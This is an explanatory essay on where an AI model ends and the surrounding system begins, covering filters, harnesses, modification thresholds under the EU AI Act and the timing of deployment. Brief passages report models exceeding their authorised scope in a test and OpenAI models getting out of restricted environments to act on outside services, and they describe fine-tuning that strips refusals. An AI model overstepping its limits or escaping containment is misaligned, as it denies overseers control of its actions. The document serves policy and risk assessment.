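| Rule-based filter | Yes | No | Outside the model, inside the system |
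| Trained filter | Yes | Yes | A separate model in the same system |

Whether a part is inside or outside the model doesn't depend on how much it affects the output. A system prompt can change almost every reply, and a higher temperature can make a model refuse less often, but both are outside the model because neither consists of trained parameters. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a system prompt is a component of the system or only an input to the model, but it is outside the model either way. A rule-based filter, such as a list of banned words, is clearly a component of the system, but it is outside the model because a person wrote its rules.

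Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between an input and an output. They differ for every input and don't persist as part of the system, though people often call them "model activations".

The retrieval database contains documents, which are data. Sun and colleagues say that a component that merely retrieves data is not an AI model. That is true of a keyword search, but many services find relevant documents with a trained embedding network, similar to the one Clearview used for faces, and that network is a model by the same test. Sun and colleagues do include training data in the scope of the model, because it shapes the weights. This makes sense for deciding who should answer a complaint about the data, although the data itself would fail their test for being a model.

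A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes how existing weights behave. In a common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes a matrix of weights, W, and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B. The network then calculates with W + BA instead of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The adapter can't produce outputs on its own, so it belongs to the same model as W. This seems right because an engineer can add BA to W permanently, delete the adapter, and get the same outputs apart from rounding. Treating adapters this way also means that a company with one base network and 20 different adapters has at least 20 models, even if it sells them all under one name.

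In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts. A small trained router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a score from the router. If the router picks 4 of 64 experts, the other 60 do nothing for that token, but the router may pick them for the next one. An expert processes only the numbers that pass between layers, so it couldn't work as a chatbot on its own. The router and all the experts therefore count as one model.

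Prompt tuning trains a short series of number lists that the software puts in front of each user's input, where a written system prompt would go. The number lists are inside the model because they are trained parameters and can't work alone, while a written prompt with the same effect is outside it. The test therefore classifies a part by how it was made rather than by what it does. This suits a lawyer who has to establish who changed what, but it is less helpful to an assessor looking for the cause of a harmful answer.

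### Several models in one system

Suppose the Tarn chat app's input filter is a small neural network that estimates the probability that each request asks for malware. In their tables, Sun and colleagues say that such a filter may be part of an AI model, but later they call filters system-level components. Both statements can be right. The filter is itself a model because it consists of trained parameters, but it is not part of Tarn-1, because it makes its own inference about whether a request is harmful and could do the same in front of another chatbot. The developer also has to choose the probability at which the filter blocks a request. Lowering this threshold from 50% to 20% would stop more attackers, and more students asking innocent questions, without changing the weights of either model.

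A filter that reads Tarn-1's activations instead of the text is harder to place. It can't run without some of Tarn-1's layers, so under the counting rule the filter and those layers form one model for detecting malware requests. The same layers belong to the model that writes the replies. For a risk claim, listing the filter as a separate safeguard is simpler, since the operator can switch it off without changing what Tarn-1 would write.

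Refusal training is different because it changes Tarn-1's own weights. In the earlier ransomware example, 1 request in 5 succeeded at the unfiltered research endpoint and 1 in 10,000 in the chat app. If the operator switched off the app's filters, by mistake or for a trusted customer, the app's success rate could rise from 1 in 10,000 towards 1 in 5, even though Tarn-1 would refuse as often as before.

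Anyone publishing a figure has to specify which safeguards were on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra did so in 0% of cases. OpenAI states the condition about safeguards only for Sol, so a reader should check whether Astra also ran without them before attributing the whole improvement to Astra's weights.

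Some systems choose between models for each request. *GPT-5*, OpenAI's system card for the 2025 release, describes GPT-5 as "a unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends partly on how complex the conversation is and whether it needs tools. The *International AI Safety Report* had used the name GPT-5 for a model and ChatGPT for the system around it, so the two documents use the same name for different units.

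GPT-5's router sends requests to networks that can each answer alone, unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts network. Developers could also reach the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API. Under the counting rule, GPT-5 is therefore a system with several models, and the router is one of them. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which doesn't fit the OECD's description of parameters that usually stay fixed, but Sun and colleagues dropped that criterion when they shortened the test.

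An update to the router can change the risk even if the models that write the answers stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the fast model gives a dangerous dose in 2% of its medical answers and the reasoning model does so in 0.5%. If the router sends 80% of medical questions to the fast model and the rest to the reasoning model, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%. If further training of the router reduces the fast model's share to 40% and the two error rates don't change, the overall rate falls to 1.1%.

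A fallback is a model that takes over a request when the usual model can't or isn't allowed to answer it. In GPT-5, smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. In other systems, the fallback receives requests that a filter blocks. Benchmark entries listed "with fallback" can therefore include answers from two models. If a filter blocks 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the main model answers 90% of the other 900 correctly, and the fallback answers 40% of the blocked ones correctly, the entry scores 85%. It would score 81% if the blocked questions counted as wrong, and perhaps 90% with the filter off.

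The 85% is a fair figure for customers who will get the same filter and fallback. It is much less useful for assessing what a thief could do with the main model's weights, because the filter probably blocked the questions closest to a dangerous subject, and on those questions the score reflects only the fallback.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra

A harness is also outside the model, since it is ordinary software without trained parameters, but it can change a score by tens of percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal. Its scores compare the AI's actions with a human baseline, so they are not simply the share of games it solves. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness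 and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what Astra can retain between moves. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and Astra can carry forward notes it selects but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses context management that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary.

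OpenAI had already explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see past moves and brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the harness was partly responsible for the low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

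ARC Prize also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Like temperature, this setting is outside the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
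| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort, so the two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points. It was also cheaper at every effort level, costing $18,817 at high effort compared with $40,705 for the Standard harness.

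With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because it put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Neither of Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, measures the model alone, because even a minimal harness determines what Astra sees before each move. The 62.7% can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because both models used the Standard harness, and it puts Astra about 55 points ahead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. That comparison inflated Astra's lead to 92 points because only Astra had the better harness.

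The 99.9% score supports a claim about what Astra can do in these games with context management designed for it. This score is closer to what a customer gets with the same features, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. It is also the safer score to use when assessing dangerous capabilities. An assessor who concluded from the Standard harness that Astra could not play these games reliably would have been wrong, and an attacker could have demonstrated the error without changing the model's weights. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and goals, so neither score supports a similar claim about open-ended work.

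ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to model the guards' patrols. These programs have no trained parameters, so they are not part of the model, but by the end of the run they had become tools in the system. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, so comparing the results with theirs would be less direct.

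Sun and colleagues place an agent's memory and planning software in the system, but leave open whether every tool the agent can use belongs there too. It seems reasonable to decide by who controls the tool. If the Tarn coding agent can order goods through a bank's payment service, the service belongs to the bank, but the agent's permission to use it is part of the agent's configuration. An assessor should record the permission whether or not the tool counts as part of the system, because removing the permission would prevent harmful purchases even if Tarn-1 still attempted them.

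### Letting the provider define the model

Sun and colleagues support a proposal by Ze Shen Chin, one of their co-authors, and Koen Holtman. The provider of a new model would state in its documentation, before anyone asks, exactly where it considers the model's boundaries to be. A company that built an app on Tarn-1 would then know whether the filters came with the model or it had to supply its own.

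The provider's definition wouldn't have to follow the technical test in every contract. Sun and colleagues accept that companies can divide responsibilities as they like, as long as each duty belongs to an identifiable party. They also argue that a provider should not escape the duties for models by bundling its model with filters and prompts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects providers to use some measures outside the weights, and lists input and output filtering among them. A provider can therefore count a filter as protection against the model's risks without claiming that the filter is part of the model.

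The weakness is that the provider chooses the boundary and may prefer a different one in each document. If Tarn's developer includes the filters in "Tarn-1", it can report that 1 in 10,000 ransomware requests succeeds. If it excludes them, it has to report 1 in 5. When it later replaces a filter, it may prefer the narrow definition so it can say the model hasn't changed. For a benchmark, it may want to include its context management. Each statement could be accurate under its own definition, but a customer who combined them would get an inaccurate description of the model.

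Regulators could reduce this freedom by adopting a technical definition, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the European Commission add theirs to its guidelines. They admit that people could call their boundary arbitrary. They also recommend that lawmakers who want to regulate more than the trained network cover the other parts explicitly instead of stretching the word "model". If regulators don't set a definition, a provider should at least use one definition throughout its documents and publish results with and without the main components around the model. ARC Prize similarly decided to list results from both harnesses, clearly labelled, on its leaderboard.

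For Tarn-1, the statement could be short:

> "Tarn-1" means the published weights and the architecture needed to run them. The chat app adds system prompt 12, web search and filter set 5, which includes a separately trained classifier. In our tests, 1 in 5 ransomware requests succeeded with Tarn-1 alone, and 1 in 10,000 succeeded in the chat app.

The hospital could then see that the low rate depends on the filters, and ask whether its own version of the app would include them. It would still rely on the developer to list every component, including any hidden behind an endpoint.

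## Deciding whether a modified model is a new model

Listing the parts of Tarn-1 doesn't settle whether it is still the same model after another month of training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same after every part has been replaced. It finds no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. The law still needs such a point, because someone has to document the altered model and may have to assess its risks. An assessor also has to ask whether the old test results still hold, which they may not, even if the model is legally the same.

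### Changes by the original provider

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "model" broadly. A general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after launch, is part of the same model. The Commission reasons that techniques such as distillation, merging sets of weights and quantisation (storing weights with less numerical precision) make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

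Tarn's developer therefore didn't create a new model by adding 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the original 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have under the draft guidelines, which treated a provider's own changes as a distinct model once they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what the developer added (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The final version applies its compute test only to other companies, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

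Under the same-model rule, the provider does not have to start compliance over for a modified model, but its existing duties continue. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also keep counting compute, because later training can take the same model past 10^25 FLOP.

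The disadvantage is that one legal "model" can include checkpoints that behave very differently. Distillation is the most awkward case. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would generally treat a distilled model as new, because the smaller network may reason less reliably or invent facts more often than the network it learned from. The Commission's guidelines seem to allow either answer for a "Tarn-1 Mini" distilled by Tarn's developer. It could count as the same model because it is a further development of Tarn-1, or as a new one if it had its own large pre-training run, which would begin a new lifecycle. A risk claim should name the checkpoint whether or not it counts as a new model.

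### Changes by another company

A company that modifies another provider's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token of further training takes 6 × 7 × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so another company would need to train the model on 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold.

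| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 0.000003% |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist collection | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
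| Ordinary threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |

The number of parameters cancels out of the compute ratio, so for ordinary fine-tuning the threshold is a third as many tokens as the original training used. The Commission made the threshold relative because a fixed one would be stricter for large models than for small ones, since larger models take more compute to train on the same amount of data.

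The fallback applies when the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. In the example, the fallback threshold is 63 times lower, so a modifier who can find the parameter and token counts should use them to estimate the original compute.

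A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold now and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". But if another company had done Tarn-1's reinforcement learning, it would have passed the threshold by using 37.5% of the original compute. It would then have been the provider of a new model, even though its weights could be identical to the developer's.

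Who modified a model isn't always obvious. If a hospital fine-tunes Tarn-1 through the developer's API, the hospital chooses the data, but the developer keeps the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is still the same model, regardless of how much compute the hospital paid for.

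The final text also seems to have a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the company doesn't meet the criterion for becoming a provider. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, the draft would have made a modifier the provider once the combined compute crossed 10^25, which would have stopped companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up the training. The final rules for modifiers don't include this provision, though the Commission could still argue that the change was significant under its general test.

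Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not require downstream modifiers to inform the original provider, which may therefore never learn of the changes. A provider that needs this information for its own compliance has to get it in other ways, such as through a licence.

### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

The fine-tune on 1,000 examples in the table uses a ten-millionth of the threshold compute, but it may still weaken the model's refusals if the examples show the model complying with requests it used to refuse. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and conclude that neither dataset size nor the number of altered parameters can reliably separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Quantisation is a more extreme case because it can change how every weight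 is stored without any further training.

Compute is probably a better measure of added capability than of removed refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Refusals are closer to what training can easily remove, so a compute threshold that is reasonable for teaching a model advanced chemistry can be far too high for training it to stop refusing questions about nerve agents.

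The European Commission gives three reasons for expecting a significant change above the threshold. Regulators and companies building on the model may need to know about its new properties. The modifier has probably used a lot of data, which matters for the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. The original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the systemic risk. This third reason implies a partial answer to the problem of refusals, because it leaves the original provider to anticipate smaller changes. Tarn's developer anticipated one in the earlier claim about the free download, by assuming that a stranger would retrain the weights to remove refusals.

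But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess that risk, so the answer doesn't cover the 70-billion-parameter model. Even above 10^25 FLOP, the original provider can't test for every purpose someone else might modify the model for. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. A chatbot that mostly produces hate speech is not a high-risk system under the Act, so if the fine-tuner isn't a provider either, nobody has to evaluate the modified model.

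### Comparing behaviour

An assessor could run both versions and measure how much their behaviour differs, instead of measuring the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to make this comparison.

The first approach compares capability profiles. Evaluators estimate each version's level in four broad domains, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, then add up the absolute differences. The distance is 2 whether an update raises all four levels by 0.5 or raises only quantitative reasoning by 2. Using the largest single difference instead would give 0.5 for the first update and 2 for the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accumulates over successive updates that move in the same direction, so a provider couldn't avoid a threshold by splitting one large change into several small ones.

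The second compares answers to individual questions, since two models can get the same score while answering differently. A measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, corrects for the agreement that accurate models would show by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly both before and after an update. Two independent models this accurate would choose the same option 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of the time. If the two versions agree on 95% of questions, CAPA, which measures agreement beyond this baseline, is 0.86. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is only 0.28, and the update has changed a quarter of the answers without changing the overall score.

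This calculation uses only each model's chosen answer. The fuller version of CAPA uses the probabilities a model gives to every option, so even an unchanged copy can score far below 1. For example, a model scores 0.25 against itself if it is certain of the right answer on half the questions and, on the other half, gives the right option 40% and each of the three wrong options 20%. A regulator would therefore have to set any threshold relative to the original model's score against itself.

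Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for the legal question, because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do and because answer-level results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. For risk claims, comparing both versions' replies to the same dangerous requests seems more informative for now. A fine-tune that removes refusals may leave every capability unchanged, so the distance between the profiles would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, but leave this for future work.

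They set no threshold for either measure because they consider setting one a policy choice. They also propose experiments to find out which easy-to-obtain measures predict behavioural change. For quantisation, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test each version. If the number of bits predicted the change in capabilities well enough, regulators could use it in place of full testing.

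### Judging the kind of change and its consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong because of the modification. Under their proposal, a modifier becomes a provider if it passes either test. They go through the common kinds of modification:

| Modification | Usual result | Exception or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
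| Retrieval from a document collection | Insubstantial | Substantial if the documents could help cause a catastrophe, such as those of a nuclear oversight agency |
| System prompt or custom chatbot | Insubstantial | Substantial if it calls for hate speech, or has the chatbot pose as a doctor without safeguards |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Substantial if the data are hateful or badly skewed |
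| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Insubstantial if tests show a stable risk profile |
| Changing weights to bypass refusals | Substantial | Compute can be very low |
| Distillation | New model | Applies even if its behaviour closely matches the original's |

Their approach would cover the hate-speech chatbot and the fine-tune on 1,000 examples. It is less predictable than a numerical threshold because two companies could scan the same modification and disagree about whether the risk is major. Under the first two rows, a company also becomes the provider of a "new" model without having changed any weights, which conflicts with Sun and colleagues' view that the model consists of its trained parameters and architecture. Hacker and Holweg partly accept this point. In their example of a retrieval system that gives factory workers outdated maintenance instructions,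 they attribute the fault to the system and leave it to liability law.

One proposal would treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the intended purpose. Assessors should be careful with this rule, because a fine-tune that makes a customer-service bot more accurate and less biased could also make it more willing to explain how to build a bomb, and the company's purpose is a poor guide to what a stranger will ask.

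### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for changes to high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. Before launch, these systems undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the changed system should count as new and undergo another assessment. If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider under Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

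CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then also uses it for promotions, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer would substantially modify the system by retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off, or using it for every job the retailer advertises.

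The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the two sets of rules can then lead to different conclusions. If the model's provider developed the newer version from the same pre-training run, it is the same model, but it may change the system's accuracy enough to make the system new. If the newer version is a different model, the system could still legally stay the same if the vendor had planned for the replacement in its assessment.

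CERRE observes that this gives vendors a strategic choice, since fewer later changes count as unforeseen if the initial assessment is broader. But planning for a change doesn't show it will be safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

Measuring the change afterwards doesn't settle whether a modification is legally substantial either. In an example report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning reduces the rate at which a language model recommends urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report treats this drop as evidence of a substantial modification but leaves the decision to lawyers, because Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold. An assessor can stop relying on the old safety results before the lawyers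 decide.

A change in one system can also affect other, unchanged systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to predict the risk of an operation and a second to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm limits for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. An update then improves the first system's predictions for elderly patients. The provider had planned for this update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores distributed differently from those used to validate it, and it may miss patients it would previously have caught.

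Chat systems like the Tarn app usually have no conformity assessment to compare with, because nobody sold them as high-risk. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing its purpose, even without any technical modification. Sources disagree about more casual use. Hacker and Holweg say that an HR department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates immediately makes its company a provider, even if people check the result. CERRE is less certain about HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

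Agents can change how they are used. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives examples such as an agent that discovers new ways to use its tools, or one that builds up a memory across sessions that gradually changes its behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count such a memory as a change to the model, because it only alters the model's input. The system can still drift from what its assessor tested without anyone releasing an update.

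### Triggers for a new assessment

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. One developer could therefore report a change that another would not.

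Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can also set triggers for new tests in their own safety frameworks. These frameworks change, so an assessor should quote the version that applied on the day of the modification and check what its triggers measure. Suppose Tarn's framework requires new tests whenever training compute has doubled or six months have passed. The developer can check the compute trigger before a training run begins, but the fine-tune on 1,000 examples would not set it off. The six-month trigger would eventually lead to tests of the fine-tune and any improvements in scaffolds, but perhaps after months of use. Neither trigger would require tests on the day the developer gave the chat app a terminal, so the framework would also need a trigger for new tools and permissions.

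### A checklist for changes

Someone responsible for a risk claim can take these steps after any change:

1. Record what changed, who changed it and when, and keep the old version so that testers can run both. With a hosted service, this depends on the operator announcing its changes.
2. If the weights changed, estimate the compute and compare it with the legal thresholds. If the system is high-risk, check whether its conformity assessment covered the change.
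3. List the risk claims that depend on the changed part.
4. Before testing, decide how large a difference would make each claim unreliable.
5. Run both versions on the same requests, with enough of them to detect that difference. With 400 requests per version, a fall in refusals from 80% to 75% could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 it probably isn't.
6. If the difference is too large, withdraw the claim until a new assessment is complete, even if the law says the model is the same.

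| Change to a Tarn product | New model under the EU guidelines? | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New checkpoint from Tarn's developer | No, if it comes from the same pre-training run | Capabilities and refusals, with and without filters |
| Fine-tune or adapter from another company | Indicated above a third of the original compute | Refusals, even after a very small fine-tune, and performance in the new field |
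| New system prompt | No | Refusals, required warnings, and whether the intended purpose has changed |
| New tool or permission | No | Harmful actions it makes possible, and planted instructions it might let in |
| New filter or blocking threshold | No, though a trained filter is a model of its own | Attack success through the app, and how many harmless requests it blocks |

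## Deciding whether a model has been deployed

California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so Tarn's developer has to know which step in its release counts as deployment. The developer trains Tarn-1, lets its staff use it, invites outside testers, sells access to a few customers, opens a public preview, announces a general release and perhaps publishes the weights. The EU AI Act and the American state laws set their thresholds at different steps. None of these thresholds marks the point at which harm becomes possible. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI models got out of restricted environments and acted on outside services while only the company had access to them.

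### What counts in the EU

In the AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses the Tarn chat app is therefore a deployer, although it has released nothing. For the company that releases the model, other terms determine when duties begin. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. "Putting into service", which applies only to systems, means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

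Suppose a German company gets access to Tarn-1 through the developer's API on 1 March, and the chat app opens to everyone in the EU on 1 May. The developer places Tarn-1 on the market on 1 March, so the model's documentation, copyright policy and training summary are due then, even though the developer has only one customer. On 1 May the developer places the chat app, which is a system, on the market, but it doesn't place Tarn-1 on the market again, because Tarn-1 is still the same model.

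The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give further examples of placing a model on the market, such as a copy on a customer's own servers or a chatbot on a website. None of the examples requires a minimum number of users. Under the last example in paragraph 53, a provider places a model on the market even without outside users if it uses the model in internal processes that it needs to supply outsiders with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Tarn's developer would therefore place an unreleased checkpoint on the market by using it to screen every request to the chat app or to reject job applicants in Dublin. Using a checkpoint only to draft the staff newsletter probably wouldn't count.

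Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A training run would normally be excluded, but the provider may still have to notify the Commission under the rule for models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before starting the large pre-training run, so a provider can have to do this before the model exists.

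### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

Paragraph 53 is guidance, and the Act itself is unclear about whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

The argument that the Act applies is simplest for systems, because the definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. If Tarn's developer gives the coding agent to staff in a Paris office, it supplies a system for its own use in the Union and is also a deployer there. Even if the agent runs only in California, the company might be covered if it sends the agent's research results to Paris, because the Act covers providers in other countries when people use a system's output in the Union.

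It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers internal use of a model than of a system. Article 2(1) covers providers who put systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research and prototype models, which likewise suggests that internal use is not covered. One reply is that "commercial activity" includes use in the provider's own business, but Pistillo concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

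He finds recital 97 more persuasive. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system has the duties for both once it puts the system into service, even if it doesn't sell it. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do much useful work, so most internal models become part of a system. On this reading, Tarn-1 comes under the Act when staff in the EU start using the coding agent, perhaps months before the first customer does. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

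The main argument against coverage is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a provider specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for an agent for AI research, but recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish the two. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, so that they can study deception, would probably be exempt, but an agent that finds ways to train the next commercial model faster would not be.

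Pistillo admits that neither scale nor purpose cleanly separates the two kinds of research. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and a study of how neural networks compute may later improve a product.

He doesn't regard Article 2(8) as an obstacle either, because it concerns work on a system before anyone puts it into service, not work done with it afterwards. This distinction may be hard to apply, because staff often test a model by using it for their work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model may go from experiment to daily reliance without a clear moment of deployment.

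The case for covering at least some internal use seems stronger. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models don't apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. That exception would be unnecessary if the Act never covered internal use. How much it exempts depends on what "essential" means. If an agent writes most of the code for a company's product, the company could argue that the agent isn't essential because its engineers would otherwise have written the code, but that argument would be hard to defend.

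Regulators may not learn much about an internal model even if the rules cover it. Kwon and Casper observe that the EU code of practice requires a detailed report on a model when its provider places it on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators mostly see the company's general safety framework. But they also accept that integrating a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. If so, the detailed report should be due for many internal models too, and regulators would be missing less information than Kwon and Casper suggest.

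### What counts in California and New York

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access doesn't count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer's own staff are not a third party, so their use doesn't require a public transparency report. It is less clear whether giving a subsidiary access counts, because the laws define "affiliate" but not "third party".

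Some duties begin well before deployment. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company and its main owners, but not its models.

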